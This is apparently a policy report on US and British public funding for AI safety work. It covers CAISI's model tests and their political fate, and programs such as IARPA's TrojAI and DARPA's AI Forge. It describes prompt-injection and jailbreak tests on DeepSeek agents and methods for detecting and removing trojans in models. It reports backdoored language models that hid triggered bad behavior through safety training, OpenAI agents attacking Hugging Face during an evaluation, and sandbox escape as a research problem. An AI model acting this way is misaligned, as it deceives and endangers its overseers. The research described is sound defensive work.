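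Even a well-designed prize favors teams that can pay for their own work until they win. The government could also overpay, now that automated researchers can improve some benchmark scores for about $1,000 in model use. Prizes are therefore best for results that are hard to achieve but easy to check, such as a method that keeps an agent inside a test environment while expert attackers try to help it escape. They are a poor way to fund new benchmarks, because the judges would first need a reliable way to tell a good benchmark from a bad one.

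## Whether a federal agency can do the work itself

Grants, contracts and prizes all need officials who can recognize good safety research. CAISI is the government's main attempt to employ such people and have them do some of the work themselves. An in-house testing center needs at least five things:

- staff skilled enough to work at an AI company
- computing power to run the models
- access to models before the public gets them
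- freedom to publish its results
- officials who use those results

CAISI has managed the first three better than its small budget would suggest. Its worst problems in 2026 were with the last two, which depend much less on money.

### What CAISI has published

The center's best-known work is on Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

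Staff also tested safety by giving AI agents malicious instructions designed to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on American models. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

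Lutnick announced these results with the words "American AI dominates," which could make a reader wonder whether CAISI's tests were impartial. Its later work is reassuring. In 2025 the center found an American model that cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 it was reporting that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro beat the closest American competitor on cost in five of seven benchmarks.

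NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* is also a good example of why a government would want its own tests. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at eight months. Some of its scores, in percent of tasks solved, show where the difference came from:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
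| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Rewriting software in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Hacking challenges chosen by CAISI (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

DeepSeek's model was nearly level on well-known public benchmarks and far behind on the others. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly.

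To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing. Each model gets an ability and each task gets a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. A single number doesn't show where a model is strong or weak (V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and lost badly in hacking), but it can be used to track the gap between countries over time.

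Much of this report isn't safety research, since skill at competition mathematics doesn't endanger anyone. The center's work on hacking is closer to the definition. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and CAISI and UK AISI published a joint test a week later. The main test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders, so the result only shows that Kimi K3 can take over small, poorly protected systems once someone gives it a way in.

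CAISI also writes guidance. According to NIST, its recent documents cover the statistics of evaluations and how to prepare for incidents during model training and testing. Such an incident occurred when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The center has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models that federal agencies might buy, and to do research with OpenMined, a nonprofit.

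Much remains to be standardized. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely AI agents act. ABC News reported that a tester who only checks whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

### Staff and computers

CAISI is small, but many people think it has some of the best technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI. ABC News reported that the center has lost staff, though its current headcount is unconfirmed.

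At the July hearing, Kratsios said hiring is hard because the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in private companies. FedScoop reported that he wanted an organization that could attract them for "tours of duty," or limited periods in government. This is a sensible way to get people with recent experience building frontier models, but a tester who expects to return to the industry may hesitate to embarrass a future employer.

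Computing seems to be a smaller problem, at least for tests. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud chips. The hacking test for Kimi K3 allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. At the highest rate DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro, ten such attempts would cost less than $3,500. The leading American models can cost far more, and so can experiments that train a model. But a center that mainly tests other people's models does not need a giant data center.

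### Access by invitation

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with CAISI since the Biden administration. In May 2026, CAISI announced it would also work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. The White House then told CAISI to take down the announcement while officials finished an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Taking down the announcement did not by itself cancel the agreements, and Transformer's sources said CAISI was still testing frontier models that summer.

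The Kimi K3 report shows how good this access can be. The testers had the safeguards on closed American models switched off to find out what the models could do at their most dangerous, which an ordinary customer cannot ask for. But the way Kimi K3 was available limited them to a few evaluations of that model, and they could estimate its overall hacking ability from only one benchmark.

Voluntary access is still fragile because a developer that disliked a result could end its cooperation. This gives CAISI a reason to avoid offending developers. Companies also have reasons to keep cooperating, and OpenAI has lobbied administration officials to preserve the center's power. One possible reason is that the alternative could be worse for them. Analysts told the Journal that developers might worry about national security officials judging a model too risky and delaying its release.

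The June 2 executive order moved some of the work to those officials. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director may decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

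### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Accounts differ on why he was out within days. Commerce officials said they had decided on someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

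The Post's explanation is more convincing, because Commerce gave no reason for changing its mind about someone it had just picked. If the Post is right, the problem affects other hiring too. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a government that rejects people for having worked at one of them loses a large share of the best candidates.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after three months. Solender and Curi reported that an official said his appointment had always been temporary, though in April the department had simply called him the center's next director. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it still had not done so by early November.

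A physics laboratory can continue its experiments for months without a permanent director, but CAISI's director also has to negotiate with AI companies and argue with other agencies. An acting head who already runs all of NIST has little time for either.

### The halt that was not quite a halt

On June 9 the Journal reported that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new executive order. The center could continue its internal work.

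Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued in a letter on June 30 that open findings help the whole research community, including other organizations that build benchmarks (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, asked Lutnick in August to justify the halt and the turnover of directors.

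News reports that CAISI "stopped publishing" are nevertheless too broad. On July 17 it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes the Chinese system as probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at the time of its release. CAISI released the Kimi K3 assessment six days later. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and the guidance on incidents.

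CAISI has publicly assessed only Chinese models since June. It includes American models only for comparison, and its written results for Kimi K3 refer to the best of them as a group without naming them. The only published pre-release tests of American models on NIST's list date from the Biden administration. As a result, the public is least informed about the models that most American companies use and whose developers disclosed the most serious known accidents of 2026.

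Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on how often Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, which the AI Action Plan told it to study. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, reported that an earlier Moonshot model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI seems to have stopped before the June order, because the DeepSeek report from May has no results on censorship either.

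Some secrecy may be justified. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, and tests that draw on classified knowledge may have to stay classified. But CAISI published Kimi K3's scores without including instructions for an attack, and it could publish an American model's scores the same way. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outside scientists can check CAISI's eight-month estimate because the center explained how it arrived at the figure.

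### Who listens to CAISI

The clearest test of the center's influence came in June, when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Mythos was very good at hacking, and Fable was a version for the general public with more safeguards. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable three days after its release.

The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* traces the decision to two events. Anthropic had given Mythos access to about 50 organizations beyond the 111 that officials had approved, including a South Korean company that officials suspected of ties to China. Then Amazon warned the administration about a security flaw in the new model. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, and Fall was briefed on what it could do, but Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the outcome.

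CAISI does not deserve all the blame for this. A testing center could not determine whether Anthropic could be trusted with its list of customers. CAISI does exist to answer questions like how dangerous the model was and whether Amazon's flaw made it much more dangerous, but no law required officials to give its answers any weight.

### Closer to the White House

The administration responded by bringing the center closer to decision-makers. According to CNA's summary of an October report by The Information, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in the spring to help manage it. Three senior CAISI officials would now move to the White House and report to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two former officials who knew about the discussions, said CAISI officials had recently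 been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected to a broader shift toward treating model safety as a national security matter. He thinks this approach favors secrecy and neglects risks to consumers and civil rights. Others told the Associated Press that working near the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

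Both sides have a point. The center's tests had little effect on the decision about Fable, so it would gain from having staff present when such decisions are made. Despite its interference, the administration has also asked Congress for far more money for CAISI than the center gets now. But Cairncross was one of the officials who stopped the center from publishing, and the new arrangement would have made him one of its supervisors. That is a good reason to expect the center to become less open as it gains influence within the government.

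White House support can also disappear quickly. In November the administration replaced Cairncross, and a person familiar with the change said Trump had thought him unqualified, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, is filling in until the Senate confirms a successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. If the October plan is still in place, CAISI's officials would answer partly to the head of the intelligence agencies, who is not known to publish test results.

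### The British comparison

UK AISI shows what a better-funded center can do. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press makes it about eight times. The disagreement is mostly about CAISI. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress. Transformer counts about $15 million, because CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. (The official figure is unconfirmed.)

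Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. With almost six times the money, it would have nearly twice as much per employee. Some of that money goes to outside grants and computing, so its researchers do not necessarily earn twice as much.

Like CAISI, UK AISI gets access to American models by agreement and has no direct power to regulate. Transformer argues that UK AISI has used that access better, saying that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This count is unconfirmed, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has long supported AI safety work. Even if the count is right, it is an imperfect measure, because developers choose what to publish and CAISI could have reported flaws privately, particularly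 when the White House did not want it to publish.

The British institute also has strong political connections. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of Britain's signals intelligence agency became its interim director. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps protect British computer networks. So a testing center can still publish when it is close to political leaders and intelligence agencies, and that closeness matters less than whether those leaders want it to publish.

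### What $10 million, $20 million or $100 million would buy

The number of researchers CAISI could employ depends on pay and computing costs. The estimates below assume that each researcher's salary, benefits and office costs total $250,000 a year. The last row raises this to $600,000, assuming Congress lets the center compete with industry. The computing costs are also assumptions.

| Yearly pay and overhead per researcher | Yearly computing per researcher | $10 million | $20 million | $100 million |
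| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $250,000 | $50,000 | 33 | 66 | 333 |
| $250,000 | $250,000 | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| $250,000 | $750,000 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| $600,000 | $250,000 | 11 | 23 | 117 |

The second row, at $500,000 per person, is the most realistic guide to CAISI's present work. In its fiscal 2027 request, NIST asked for $16.053 million to add 34 positions, or about $472,000 each. At $500,000 per person, the center could afford about 20 people on its appropriation, 30 with the loan and 54 on the $27 million the administration requested.

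Computing could easily push the cost higher. The outside investigators at OpenAI each used about $22,000 of computing per day. At that rate, $250,000 would last a researcher 11 days and $750,000 would last 34. Most researchers would not use that much all year, but a center that wanted to investigate several incidents as thoroughly would have costs closer to those in the third row.

A staff of 20 is small for CAISI's list of duties. Divided equally among hacking, biology, chemistry and AI agents, it would provide five people for each subject and leave nobody for standards or assessing foreign models. With twice the staff, CAISI could test more models and spend longer on each. At $20 million, the center could do what it does now "maybe a little bit better," Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer.

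To reach 200 people, the center would have to find around 180 more researchers in a field where companies are also hiring, so it would make more sense to grow over several years and spend some of the early money on computing and outside contracts. A budget of $100 million would put CAISI slightly ahead of the implied British budget, so at least one government is using a similar sum for this kind of work.

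Federal law caps most civil servants' salaries, so NIST could receive $100 million and still be unable to match a company's offer. For the center to pay more, Congress would have to give it special authority over hiring and pay as well as more money. Without that authority, the center could use extra money to hire more people at the same salaries, which would ease the workload but do less to attract someone who could earn several times as much elsewhere.

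### Problems that money would not solve

If Congress had given CAISI $100 million in January 2026, the White House could still have removed Burns, stopped the center from publishing assessments, and made little use of its tests when restricting Fable. A larger staff would have produced more reports, but nobody outside the government could have read them.

Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would protect it from hostile administrations and help it attract talent. A law would certainly make CAISI harder to abolish. But Congress created NIST by law, and White House officials still gave orders to a center inside it. A law would have to be more specific to make a difference. For example, it could require CAISI to publish a summary of each assessment within 90 days, with dangerous details removed and a written explanation for anything withheld. H.R. 9363 permits publication but does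 not require it.

Congress could make agencies consult the center in a similar way. Before restricting a model on safety grounds, officials would have to obtain CAISI's technical assessment and explain any disagreement in writing. They should still be able to overrule the assessment, because a decision about a company's foreign customers involves more than test scores.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of NIST or to another department, such as Energy, Defense or State. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security work. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose job of promoting American business can conflict with publishing bad news about American products. A move might reduce that conflict, but the orders that caused the most trouble in 2026 reportedly came from the White House, and all these departments answer to the President.

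A legal right to test models would solve the access problem most directly. Developers could no longer threaten to withdraw, so CAISI could criticize them more freely. But the right would also give conservatives who fear a new regulator a much better argument. UK AISI has apparently found many flaws without that right, so Congress could reasonably start with publication and hiring, and add compulsory access if a major developer refused to cooperate.

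## What publicly funded AI safety programs have produced

Federal agencies were paying universities and contractors for AI safety research years before CAISI existed. Their programs have produced detection methods, test collections and some useful findings about how hard the problems are. There is little public evidence that any of these programs has made an AI system in everyday use safer. TrojAI, the best documented, was an intelligence program that ended before the current debate began. The newest, AI Forge, still listed no funded projects on its public site in late November 2026.

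### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, NSF invited universities and nonprofit research organizations to propose ways of building AI systems whose safety could be established with high confidence. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over fiscal 2023 and 2024. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 for three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million for four.

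Open Philanthropy, whose support for RAND came up in the dispute over NIST's grants later that year, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. If that money was part of the $20 million, private donors paid a quarter of the cost. NSF held an open competition and barred employees of Open Philanthropy and its partner, Good Ventures, from taking part in any proposal, even without pay. Lawmakers found precautions like these missing at NIST.

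NSF also refused to fund projects that would improve safety mainly by improving accuracy on standard tasks. It thus had a rule against safetywashing a year before Ren and colleagues published their paper on the subject. (It excluded research on securing systems against attackers too, so a project on jailbreaks would probably have needed another funder.)

The first awards went to 11 projects and totaled $10.9 million, or about $990,000 each, according to NSF. Most concern robots, vehicles, power grids or other machines that learn. Three of them show the range of approaches:

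- Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison are working on detecting unfamiliar data. A vision system that knows only road signs may confidently read an advertisement as a speed limit, when it should notice that the image is unlike anything in its training.
- A team in Illinois and South Carolina is designing "Data-enabled Simplex." The name refers to an older engineering design in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over when a more complicated one gets close to danger. Engineers then need to prove only that the backup and the switch are safe.
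- At the University of Virginia, researchers are searching for rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, so that they can fix the software and test it again.

Only two of the 11 projects are clearly about generative AI. Harvard researchers are seeking mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behavior, and a team at UCLA and Illinois is developing ways to check and enforce safety limits on what a model generates. Some of the other projects' methods could be applied to generative AI, but not easily. A drone can switch to a simple controller and land, but a chatbot has no simple, proven backup that can answer a legal question, so it can only refuse.

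NSF said it would consider the program a success if future developers could explain informally why a system was safe in unpredictable conditions and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. There is no confirmed final evaluation against that standard, and one would be early, because a four-year grant from 2023 runs into 2027. The second-round awards and the papers that came out of the grants are also unconfirmed. NSF has archived the call for proposals, which had its last deadline in January 2024.

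NSF and NIST also jointly fund a broader institute, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society. This group of universities, led by the University of Maryland, has a $20 million federal award. In August 2026 it awarded just over $515,000 to five small projects (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). One is meant to make autonomous drones safer. Others study how people express trust in AI or help local governments with AI policy. That work is worthwhile, but most of it isn't safety research in the sense used here.

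### Explanations, deception and DARPA

DARPA began its Explainable AI program in 2016, according to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019). The agency wanted to develop models that could explain their decisions without losing much accuracy, and to help users know when to trust them.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), an account of one contractor's work, reported that causal models can support rich explanations. A causal explanation describes what would have changed a decision, such as that a game-playing agent turned left because an enemy was near and would otherwise have gone straight. But many agents that seemed to perform well were too brittle for the researchers to explain usefully. People also formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of the AI and were slow to give them up.

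That last finding matters for safety because a bad explanation can make someone trust a system more than they should. Researchers often don't test for this. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) complain that most studies in the field compare a new kind of explanation with no explanation, and they think almost anything would look better than nothing. A harder test would give some users a plausible but false explanation and see whether they noticed.

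Explainable AI, which began in 2016, did not solve the problem for large language models. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for researchers applying to the agency's newest program, says that many current methods show only that a feature mattered to a decision, not what caused the decision. It adds that interpretability methods "do not currently scale."

In 2019 DARPA announced a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD, to defend models against inputs crafted to fool them. Such attacks work because many tiny changes can add up. A very simple image classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by 1 or −1 and add up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction changes the total by 100, but nobody would notice the difference in the picture. Real models are more complicated but have a similar weakness.

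*A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021) describes a cycle in which each defense stopped the known attacks and then failed against new ones. DARPA wanted GARD to produce better measures of robustness and defenses that would work against several attacks at once. GARD's final scores are unconfirmed. Jailbreaks pose much the same problem for language models, and DARPA evidently does not consider the problem solved, since it made robustness against attack one of AI Forge's three original subjects.

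Another DARPA program from that period, Assured Autonomy, sought evidence that vehicles and other machines that learn would stay safe in use. Its cost and final results are unconfirmed as well. DARPA returned to the goal of strong assurance in February 2026, when it launched CLARA. According to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026), companies usually attach logical reasoning tools to a language model as an extra. CLARA's researchers are supposed to build learning and logical proof into the same system, so that people can verify its conclusions. The program is too new to have results.

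### TrojAI and the search for hidden behavior

IARPA started work in 2020 on TrojAI, a program about trojans, which are hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model and can later switch on with a particular input, called a trigger. For example, an attacker could poison the training data of a model that guards a computer network so that it ignores any traffic with a secret marker. The model would pass ordinary tests because the testers would not know the marker.

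Four teams of companies and universities, which IARPA selected through a public call for bids, developed ways to detect trojans and, from 2022, to remove them. NIST and other laboratories built collections of clean and poisoned models, kept some hidden, and ran the teams' software on them. Outsiders could also take part through a public leaderboard. IARPA does not publish what the program cost, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, gives an unusually frank account of what failed.

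The teams settled on two main methods. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast because nobody has to run the model, but it works poorly on large ones. Trigger inversion takes more computing and was arguably more successful. It works roughly like this:

1. Choose an output that an attacker might want, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit.
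2. Add a small patch or phrase to many ordinary inputs.
3. Keep adjusting the patch or phrase to make the model give that output more often.
4. If something very small works on nearly everything, treat the model as suspicious.

The usual measure of success was the chance that a detector would rate a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect detection scores 1.00. Here are the best scores for trigger inversion in some of the rounds:

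| Round | What the models did | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2020 | Classified images | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judged whether a text was positive or negative | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answered questions about a text | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Found objects in images | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Spotted hackers' network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) | 1.00 |

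These scores are good, but detection would be harder in practice. In one of the collections, half of the 288 models had trojans. Suppose instead that only 1 in 1,000 models on a public download site is poisoned, and a detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 10 percent of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 999. An agency could use it to decide which models to examine more closely, but not which to ban.

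The perfect score on language models is the most surprising result, since Reese and colleagues also call those models an unsolved security challenge. The score was probably perfect because the test was easy. Each trigger was a fixed string of text with a fixed response, and the evaluators included a poisoned model only if every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. A real attacker could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, and there are far too many possible triggers of that kind to search.

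An attacker might also use a trigger that works only sometimes. The evaluators tested the four detectors with perfect scores on a set that included less reliable trojans. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case it fell to roughly the level of guessing. The evaluators had only 12 models with these trojans, so the result is uncertain. In an earlier round on question answering, unreliable triggers lowered the typical detector's score only slightly, by less than 0.05.

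The evaluators also tried tools from interpretability research on trojans they already knew about. A linear probe is one of the simplest. It averages a model's internal activations on inputs where the trojan is active, averages them again where it isn't, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction inside the model, and a new input gets a score according to how far its activations point that way:

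score = activations · (average when active − average when inactive)

Across 40 language models, the best probes averaged 0.998 for trojans that had learned to respond right after the trigger and 0.865 for those that had learned to respond at any later point. In most cases the signal was clear by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. However, the evaluators needed examples of each trigger to build the probe. The method would therefore help a company watch for a trigger it already knew, but finding an unknown one is harder. A more ambitious tool, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to break a model's activations into meaningful features without such examples. In a comparison of one clean and one poisoned model, it did not reveal a feature for the trojan.

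Removing a trojan is hard because a crude repair also damages the model. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack they eliminated by the share of normal accuracy they preserved. If a trigger worked every time before a repair and 20 percent of the time afterward, and accuracy fell from 90 to 81 percent, the score would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. On image classifiers, deleting suspicious connections scored 0.52. The research institute SRI trained a separate network to correct the model's internal activations and scored 0.97, though the final report also gives the score as 0.94. After that repair, the trigger still worked 7 percent of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain a repaired model is clean.

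TrojAI's work is relevant to more than sabotage because a model could also acquire hidden bad behavior without an attacker. TrojAI researchers found "natural trojans," in which a model learns a false shortcut, such as expecting cows wherever there is grass. An AI system that behaved well only during testing would be more worrying. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which language models with planted triggers kept their bad behavior through standard safety training. Training the models on attempts to provoke that behavior sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger better and hide the behavior.

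The program's influence on other researchers is easier to establish than its effect on products. Reese and colleagues describe its test collections as a standard in the field, although they had hoped more outsiders would participate. On commercial and government impact, they mainly discuss future threats and do not name a company or agency that caught a trojan with the program's tools.

Detectors tended to overfit, relying on quirks of a particular round, and teams had to do a lot of work to move from images to language. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which supports giving grants to a few groups with different ideas.

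### AI Forge

In June 2026 DARPA and NSF, working with CAISI, opened AI Forge, the program on interpretability, control and robustness that the AI Action Plan called for. University teams do the research, while AI companies provide access to their models and computing. The nonprofit Riverside Research handles applications, and a governing council picks the winners after a day of pitches.

The design resembles the consortium that the Federation of American Scientists had proposed, but the Federation would have let companies keep full commercial rights to the results. AI Forge's projects should use permissive open-source licenses, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. This is an improvement because, by the underinvestment argument, public money should pay for methods that any developer can copy.

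DARPA itself argues that military and intelligence agencies need AI that works in life-or-death situations, and that companies neglect the research because it has no immediate commercial payoff. However, eight leading AI companies helped choose the research problems at a workshop in January 2026. They know the technology best, but they also have a reason to suggest research they would otherwise have to pay for.

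One of the problems is how to build a sandbox, an environment that an AI agent cannot leave, without slowing the agent down too much. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each check takes one second, checking every action beforehand would add almost three hours. Requiring approval for only the riskiest 1 percent would add 100 seconds, and monitors could review the rest afterward, but someone would still have to work out which actions are the riskiest.

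DARPA published this challenge a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its officials picked an important problem. Since OpenAI now has its own reason to work on that problem, the public benefit would come mainly from designs that smaller developers and government agencies could use too.

The program has not yet produced anything to evaluate. At the end of August, after the first round had closed, its website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. By November 25, 16 months after the Action Plan, it had a new list of challenges, including how to control AI systems that do research by themselves, but still showed no awards, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. Once funded, each project has only 12 months to produce something, which may suit a test or a software tool better than basic research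 on why models behave as they do.

### Two British bets

Britain has two grant programs. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million, some of it from companies and foundations, to support many approaches to alignment. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, planned to spend £59 million on Safeguarded AI, which pursues a single approach.

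Under ARIA's original plan, researchers would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as a power grid, and state precisely what must not happen. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid and supply a proof that the chance of a forbidden outcome was below a set limit. A much simpler program would check the proof before anyone used the proposal, so nobody would have to trust the AI system. But the proof would be only as reliable as the model of the grid, and it is far from clear how anyone would write such a model for an assistant that talks to millions of people.

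If ARIA's approach works, it could offer much stronger assurance than any benchmark, but the Alignment Project is less likely to fail entirely because one idea is wrong. Current application and award figures, and any later changes of direction, are unconfirmed for both programs.

### Could the field use more money?

AI Forge seems to turn away many applicants, so it looks as if it could easily spend more. DARPA's *AI Forge* web page presents nearly 130 responses to its request for information as proof of urgent nationwide demand. In the first round, each university could submit one proposal for up to $1.5 million. If all 129 institutions did so and asked for the maximum, the total would be about $194 million, seven times what the administration requested for CAISI.

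This is weak evidence that the field could use $194 million well. A university loses little by expressing interest, and a response is not a reviewed research plan. Even a true ratio of applications to awards could mislead, because it doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were good. Two programs could each receive 100 proposals and fund 10. If reviewers at the first thought 35 were good enough, more money could fund up to 25 more good projects. If reviewers at the second liked only the 10 they funded, more money would go to work they had judged to be poor.

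Applicants can also make demand look larger than it is by sending the same idea to several funders. AI Forge's rules may make it look smaller, because each university can submit only one proposal, even if it has five strong teams, and the proposal's lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident, which excludes some qualified people.

NSF expected to make about nine awards a year under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and made 11 in the first round, so it had no trouble finding projects that its reviewers considered worth about $1 million each. That supports a program of roughly the same size, but is little evidence for or against one ten times as large. The most useful figure would be the number of proposals that reviewers rated highly but NSF could not afford to fund. Congress could ask for it before deciding on a bigger budget, and collecting it would cost almost nothing.

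### Results on paper and in use

Papers and tools are real results, but they do not make anyone safer by themselves. A program could show an effect on a deployed system if, for example, a developer used a TrojAI detector to find a trojan before releasing a model, or a carmaker fixed a fault that NSF-funded research had found. Such cases may exist without being public. In the table, a dash means the amount or result is unconfirmed.

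| Program | Money and dates | Papers and tools | Demonstrated effect on deployed systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned for awards in fiscal 2023 and 2024 | 11 projects in the first round; resulting papers — | — |
| DARPA, Explainable AI | Began in 2016; cost — | Methods of explanation and studies of how users misunderstand AI | — |
| DARPA, Assured Autonomy | — | — | — |
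| DARPA, GARD | Announced in 2019; cost — | — | — |
| IARPA, TrojAI | Began in 2020, final report in 2026; cost not public | Detectors, repair methods, public test collections and many papers | —; the tests used models built for the purpose |
| DARPA and NSF, AI Forge | Opened in 2026; up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | Lists of research problems | None yet |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | About £15 million at its launch in 2025 | — | — |
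| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million planned | — | — |
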